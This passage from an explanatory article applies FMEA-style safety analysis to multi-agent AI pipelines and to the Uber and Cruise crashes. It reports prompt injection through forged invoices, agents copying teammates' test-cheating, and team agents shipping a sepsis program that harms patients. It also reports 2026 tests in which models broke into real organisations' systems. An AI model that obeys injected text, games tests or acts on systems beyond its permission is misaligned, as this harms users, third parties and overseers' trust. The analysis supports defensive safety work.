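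The same outcome can also call for different remedies. *SSCBench* (2026) observes that after an injected error, later tool calls may show the agent the correct information in time, too late, or never. For example, a planner might pay an invoice twice after a faulty search. If a later search showed the first payment before the planner made the second, the planner ignored evidence and needs a better check. If nothing showed it, checking the planner's reasoning would not have helped, and the database connection needs fixing. A detection score should therefore state what information the agent had when it acted.

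### Free text has no fixed set of wrong values

NASA's checklist covers data that could be missing, wrong, out of range, out of sequence or overwritten. A sentence has no range to check, and there is no limit to the number of ways to paraphrase an instruction badly. A summary of an instruction with five constraints can leave out one or more of them in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways, not counting summaries that keep a constraint but change its meaning.

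The analyst can make the list finite by writing down what each handoff must preserve. The three distortions that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed (dropping, narrowing and broadening) can then serve as guidewords, much as "more" and "less" do in a hazard and operability study. Five constraints and three guidewords give 15 rows for each handoff. The clerk, for instance, wanted to be asked before anyone received more than £5,000. A summary that broadens the planner's authority might apply the £5,000 limit to each payment, and the planner could then pay one supplier two invoices of £3,600 without asking.

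These rows cover only constraints that someone has stated, and they leave out text that should not be there. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a forged invoice could contain the sentence "the clerk has already approved this payment". Microsoft's testers found that instructions hidden in outside content were the most reliable way into a system. An analyst can add a failure mode, "data contains an instruction", to each connection that carries outside text. But nobody can list every wording an attacker might use, so engineers would have to limit what the planner can do after reading such an instruction.

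### The plan decides which connections exist

HiP-HOPS, the program that traces failures through an architecture, needs a diagram that stays the same while the system runs, but a planner chooses its next connection as it goes. With five choices at each of ten steps, it has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 9.8 million. An interface FMEA avoids this growth by having rows for connections instead of sequences, though a row may then rely on a connection that the planner never uses.

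Agents often skip tools or other agents that the design expects them to use. Kraishan placed two of the faults on tools that the reference solutions used, but in more than a quarter of those trials the fault never fired because the agent did not call the tool. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents often contacted no other agent, even with a directory of agents available. Whether they did depended mainly on whether the task named the documents that another agent held. No agent in their runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In the invoice pipeline, an analyst might list the checking agent as a safeguard in a dozen rows, but the planner might skip it because the invoices look routine.

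Some evidence suggests that engineers can predict a system's failures from its configuration. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised one another's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view. Agents that worked in sequence committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Agents that sought consensus settled on a midpoint, a failure that fitted no single MAST mode. The paper describes such predictions as feasible, but three cases examined after the failures occurred are weak evidence.

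An agent may also use a connection that nobody listed. An agent that can run its own scripts can reach anything the computer's network access allows, and in several cybersecurity tests in 2026 agents reached real outside systems. The analyst should therefore derive the connections from the agent's permissions rather than its plan. Pan and colleagues advise restricting an agent as if it were an untrusted service account and having an independent program check every action it proposes. An analyst can then list everything that program allows. If it allows general-purpose scripts, the list would be too long to complete, so engineers must first confine or remove those scripts.

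### Teams that behave worse than their members

Even a complete list of connections may not reveal how a group behaves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of a manager and eight programmers running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 example records, and their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient.

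The two goals could not both be met. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A manufacturer could not have predicted either result by testing agents individually.

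Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data. When they did see that the program would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it, because the problem lay outside their own module. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, although the link was much weaker in the news task.

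An analyst could have anticipated this failure with a functional FMEA. For the function "test whether the assembled program catches sepsis", the obvious failure mode is "no function" and the obvious cause is that no agent has the job. An interface table would not list this failure, because the missing test is not a message between two agents. The most reliable remedy also assigned responsibility for the function. The manager appointed one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a safety specification for everyone. Together, these measures brought the sepsis teams' results back into the range of the single agents' results.

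The safeguards that an FMEA team would probably have listed did much worse. Neither a group chat nor peer review among the agents reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. All five models came from one company, so the size of these effects may differ for other companies' models.

Agents can also change one another's behaviour by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy that test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

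An occurrence score from tests of single agents would therefore be far too low for a team. If each of 16 agents cheats independently 7 per cent of the time, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one does, and a single accepted cheat may spread to most of the others. The score also depends on small details of the instructions. Among agents that saw no teammate's work, adding a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 agents in 68 to 30 in 68.

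Vaid's test of a reviewer is harder to fit into an FMEA. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so an analyst would give the failure an excellent detection score and consider it controlled. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled "rejected". The reviewer would probably catch most of those cheats too, so the immediate effect is mainly wasted work, but a weaker reviewer would let more through. The reviewer's row in the FMEA would need a further effect, "other agents read the rejected work", which few analysts would have included before this experiment.

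Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12 per cent after three rounds when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, however, every agent followed the rule. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so they do not show how readily other kinds of misconduct spread.

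### Typed tools and fixed workflows

Engineers can reply that these difficulties come from giving agents too much freedom. A typed interface accepts only declared fields and kinds of value, such as a supplier number that exists in the database. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps, and a language model does only the work within a step. For invoices, the steps might be to find unpaid invoices, check the supplier, compare the invoice with the order, get approval if necessary, and pay.

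The system then has few enough failure modes to list. Five steps have four handoffs. If each handoff carries four fields (supplier number, invoice number, amount and status) and each field can fail in five ways, the table has 80 rows. At five minutes a row, that is less than a day's work. Reviewing all 3,160 pairs of rows at the same rate would take one person about six and a half weeks, which a bank might consider worthwhile.

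Typed interfaces should also make some failures easier to notice, because a program that rejects a badly formed value produces an explicit error, the kind that Kraishan's agents usually treated as a problem. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. It compared plain handoffs with structured ones, which validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. On programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was right 99.2 per cent of the time. With Gemini as planner and executor and the weaker GPT-4o as critic, plain handoffs gave 71.7 per cent, close to the 69.3 per cent that GPT-4o achieved alone. Structured handoffs raised this to 98.4 per cent.

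On logic questions, the same change added at most 3.8 points. Across all 24 combinations of models and tests, accuracy rose in 17, fell slightly in five and stayed the same in two. These results come from older models answering multiple-choice questions, but the pattern is plausible because a better format can stop a later model from discarding a correct answer, but does little if the earlier models reasoned badly.

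A wrong value can also fit the format, as when a real supplier's number on the wrong invoice passes every type check. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests this case by giving a tool a wrong argument that matches the tool's schema, the formal description of its fields, and comparing the result with a clean run. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) does the same with tax records, replacing a correct record with a valid one that cites a plausible but wrong rule. Typed interfaces therefore remove many of the format mismatches in Shah and colleagues' sample but leave the errors that agents are worst at noticing.

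A fixed structure does not prevent every group effect either. Srinivasan and colleagues' basic team already had a simple fixed structure, in which the manager divided the work into eight modules and the programmers could not message one another. The division into modules left nobody responsible for the whole program. A workflow written by engineers could have the same gap, although they would at least have a fixed list of functions to check for it.

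Fixed workflows help most with approval. If the planner decides when to consult the clerk, an attacker can try to persuade it that no approval is necessary. Microsoft recommends that ordinary code trigger the approval request, and that the request's description come from the tool calls rather than the agent's account of them. The rule still has to match what the clerk meant. A program that compares each payment with £5,000 would let through the two invoices of £3,600 to the same supplier, so it has to add up the payments to each supplier. The clerk's instruction doesn't specify a period for that total, so someone has to choose one.

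## Would these methods have found the failures behind known accidents?

The braking function and the invoice pipeline are invented examples, so not surprisingly their tables contain the dangerous rows. Real accidents are a harder test, and three have detailed public accounts: an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which AI models broke into real organisations' systems. A form of FMEA passes the test only if an analyst could have written the row for the failure using what the company knew before the accident.

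### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and detected the woman when the car was still about 100 metres away.

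| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her; software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between "other" and "vehicle"; software expected her to stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and again expected her to stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
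| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It also treated every "other" object as stationary, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing.

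Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after recognising an emergency before braking hard. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, assuming the brakes responded immediately.

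The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 16 km/h in the other three.

That left the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

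An interface FMEA would have been the best way to find the discarded positions. Classification is one of the fields that perception passes to path prediction, and an analyst who asked what happens when it changes could have found the answer from the design documents alone. Fault injection would also have worked, because an engineer who made the classification change repeatedly in a simulated crossing would have seen the car fail to brake, even without knowing the rule that caused it.

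The result of a functional FMEA depends on how the analyst words the requirement. The one-second wait was correct behaviour under the software's own specification, so "delayed function" would not apply, but it is an obvious failure if the requirement is to stop for people on the road. The wording also determines whether the analysis covers pedestrians away from crossings. Uber knew about them, since its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and it trained operators on a closed course to watch for them.

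A use-related FMEA would have included the most obvious failure mode, an operator looking at a phone instead of the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, although it rarely checked the videos and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. In autumn 2017, it also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

It is harder to judge whether these methods would have caught the problem with switching off the Volvo's braking. Engineers had found a conflict at an interface and resolved it by removing a safeguard. An analyst would have seen the consequences only by going back to every FMEA row that relied on that braking.

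### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in a traffic lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise commissioned a law firm's report, mainly about what the company had told officials, and filed it with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). An appendix contains a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which concluded that no single root cause could be assigned. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the law firm's report and Exponent's analysis. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

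The car's software chose its response to a collision based partly on the type of object and the side of the car it had hit. It recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the woman. Cruise explains that the software therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed by preventing the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

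The car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. It stopped again only because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

A single row in an interface table could have covered the Cruise dragging accident. The field would be "side of impact", the failure mode "wrong", and the effect that the car drives on with someone underneath. The analyst would not have needed to consider a double failure or have any test data, because Cruise's design already responded differently to front and side impacts.

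However, many analysts would have stopped at the collision, which is the end effect in the braking function's tables and in the simulations of Autoware and MoSAFE. The dragging began after the collision. The "phase of operation" column in the military table could have prompted analysts to consider what happens next, but only if someone had listed "just after a collision" as a phase.

A double-failure matrix would have added the pair "wrong side of impact" and "wrong lane on the map". With a correct map, the car might have had no reason to move, although Exponent did not consider the map error a leading cause. A use-related FMEA would have exposed the lack of a human check, because an analyst listing the remote assistants' tasks would naturally include deciding whether the car may move after hitting someone, and would then have found that the car did not wait for their decision.

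Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It began to brake about a quarter of a second before it hit her. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that indicated a collision, but it did not check for collisions between other road users. None of the standard failure categories leads to "another driver throws a pedestrian into the lane", so an analyst could have reached that event only by analysing a scenario, as Molloy and McDermid did for lane centring.

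### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which a model did so and then broke into a real organisation's systems. Each test required the model to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

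The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment had left it connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models also ran without the safeguards built into released versions, as is standard in such tests. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

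An interface FMEA lists only intended connections, and this connection was not intended. To find the failure, the analyst would also have had to go through the empty cells of the matrix, with "connected by mistake" as the failure mode. In the invoice pipeline, this would add only 18 rows to the existing 60, because 18 of the 30 possible connections are empty. A functional FMEA reaches the same failure more directly, through the function "keep the model inside the test environment".

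Once the environment was connected, the only remaining protection was the model's judgement that something was wrong. An analyst should have been as wary of listing this as a safeguard as of listing Uber's operator. The prompt weakened this protection further by giving the model a false reason to treat every machine as part of the exercise.

Engineers could have measured this safeguard by fault injection, for example by connecting the environment to a network of decoys and recording whether the model stopped, but they would have needed many runs. According to TechSpot, the first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including such a run. The rate could be much higher in a trial designed to put real-looking targets within the model's reach.

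An FMEA row for the misconfiguration would not have covered every case. In a separate incident reported in August, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The relevant function was "act only on permitted systems", and the failure was in the model's conduct.

### Which form would have had a row

The assignments below are judgements, and another analyst might move some of them.

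| Contributing condition | Form with a row for it | What the company knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Tempe:** classification kept changing | Functional, interface | Uber expected errors from software under development |
| **Tempe:** each change discarded earlier positions | Interface, simulation | Its engineers had designed the rule |
| **Tempe:** software held back the brakes | Simulation; functional if the requirement is about the road | Its engineers had designed this rule too |
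| **Tempe:** Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Interface, if the analyst also examines the remedy | Uber and Volvo had both judged the systems incompatible |
| **Tempe:** operator looked at a phone while the software failed | Use-related, double-failure | 18 operators had broken the phone policy |
| **San Francisco:** another driver threw a pedestrian into the lane | None reliably | Pedestrians and other drivers break rules |
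| **San Francisco:** front impact recorded as a side impact | Functional, interface | The two impacts led to different responses |
| **San Francisco:** wrong side of impact and wrong map together | Double-failure | Maps contain errors |
| **San Francisco:** car moved before remote staff could look | Use-related | The car needed nobody's approval to move |
| **2026 tests:** environment connected to the internet | Functional, use-related; interface if it covers forbidden connections | An outside organisation ran the environment |
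| **2026 tests:** models disregarded signs that the systems were real | Simulation, with decoys | The usual safeguards were off |

Ten of the 11 conditions have a row in at least one form, but no single form covers more than five. An interface FMEA covers the most, but two of its five rows depend on the analyst going beyond the usual checklist. Double-failure analysis contributes least, with only two rows, one of which also appears in the use-related table.

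### Why the table flatters the methods

Anyone who knows how an accident happened can pick out the right row, and a failure mode as broad as "wrong" will fit almost any accident. Tracing the effect is harder. The braking function's interface table has a row for a wrong class, but the effect it lists is that the planner predicts the wrong walking pace. An Uber analyst could have written the same row, scored it as moderate and never discovered that a change of class also deleted the object's history.

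Scoring could also have given the relevant failure a low priority. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and in none did a test car hit a pedestrian. An occurrence score based on that record would have made unnecessary braking, which the one-second wait was meant to reduce, look like a more pressing problem than hitting a pedestrian.

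Cruise's record would have been similarly misleading, because its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. After the crash, according to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". People who thought this would probably have deleted the row or given it the lowest occurrence score. Ranking by severity alone, as FDA does for use errors, would have kept the row from being dismissed as unlikely.

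Listing a failure in an FMEA row also doesn't prevent it. Uber already knew about both jaywalkers and operators' phones, and it responded by training the operators and disciplining those it caught using phones. The NTSB found that the division running the tests had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It listed the division's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing causes. Uber would have learned little new about phones from use-related analysis, though the analysis might have forced someone to decide whether one operator was enough.

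### FMEA against system-theoretic process analysis

Comparing methods on the same system avoids some of these problems, because the analysts do not know the answer in advance. FMEA is usually compared with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. The analyst draws a diagram of which parts of the system control which others, then asks what would happen if each command or signal were missing, unsafe, too early, too late or stopped too soon.

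*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher had already done the STPA for an earlier study. A second researcher, who had not read the STPA results, did the FMEA from the same documents. The two analyses took roughly the same time, though nobody measured it precisely.

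The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Because the methods describe hazards at different levels of detail, 13 of the FMEA's hazards correspond to 11 of the STPA's. Merging the matching hazards leaves 30 distinct ones.

| Kind of hazard | Found by both | FMEA only | STPA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct hazards | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Involving interaction between components | 3 | 0 | 2 |
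| Involving software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Involving failure of a component | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Involving the system as a whole | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Involving human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some hazards belong to more than one kind, so the columns do not sum to the totals. The study's text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 found only by STPA, but its list of matches supports the figures above.

STPA found all five interaction hazards and FMEA found three. This fits the usual claim that STPA is better at finding interaction hazards, but a difference of two could easily be due to the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in research.

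The hazards each method missed are more informative than the totals. The STPA identified three hazards involving unnecessary braking, the danger that worried Uber's engineers, and no row of the FMEA matched any of them. The STPA missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA, 80 out of a possible 125. It also missed an attacker impersonating a sensor.

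Neither analysis found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but its first safeguard is a driver who responds to a warning. The STPA also rated a missing warning as negligible because automatic braking would still prevent the collision if everything else worked. This rating assumes a single failure, although STPA is meant to go beyond that assumption. An analyst using either method in this way would have underrated the danger of the distracted operator in Tempe.

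The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. One found 19 hazards and the other 22, with 11 in common. If they missed hazards independently of each other, there would be about 38 in total, about eight of which neither found. The true number missed is probably higher, because they worked from the same documents and likely shared some blind spots.

Sulaman and colleagues found STPA better at finding causes, especially lost or delayed signals, while FMEA had the advantage of ranking what it found. They concluded that the methods complemented each other. They also describe earlier comparisons that favoured STPA more strongly. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause that the traditional methods had found, and others in software and system integration. For an air traffic procedure, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from the official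 analysis. Sulaman and colleagues note, however, that people who helped develop STPA took part in earlier comparisons of this kind.

Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, a method in which analysts describe how each interaction between a user and a system could go wrong. In their experiment, also recounted by Sulaman and colleagues, misuse cases were better for finding failures in user interactions, and FMEA was better for finding failures in the system's inner workings. This supports using a separate table for human use.

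### Comparisons for learned components

The collision avoidance system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed is only partly informative about learned components. They took its description from patents and published papers, chose a simple version of the object detection, and did not examine the errors a trained detector makes.

An analyst using STPA would have counted the one-second wait in Tempe as unsafe even though the software worked as designed, because the analyst checks whether a brake command comes too late to prevent harm, not whether it comes later than specified. STPA would have had no such advantage for the detector, where an analyst would reach "wrong object status" and then face the same lack of known causes as in a functional FMEA.

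Sulaman and colleagues propose a larger trial in which two or more teams of three or four analysts each use one method, with a comprehensive list of hazards as the benchmark. For learned components, the benchmark could come from investigated incidents, with the teams given only documents written beforehand. Less famous incidents would work better than those in Tempe and San Francisco, because most safety engineers already know what happened there. Organisers would also need to count the table rows that never led to an incident, because a team could find every hazard by writing a table too long to use.
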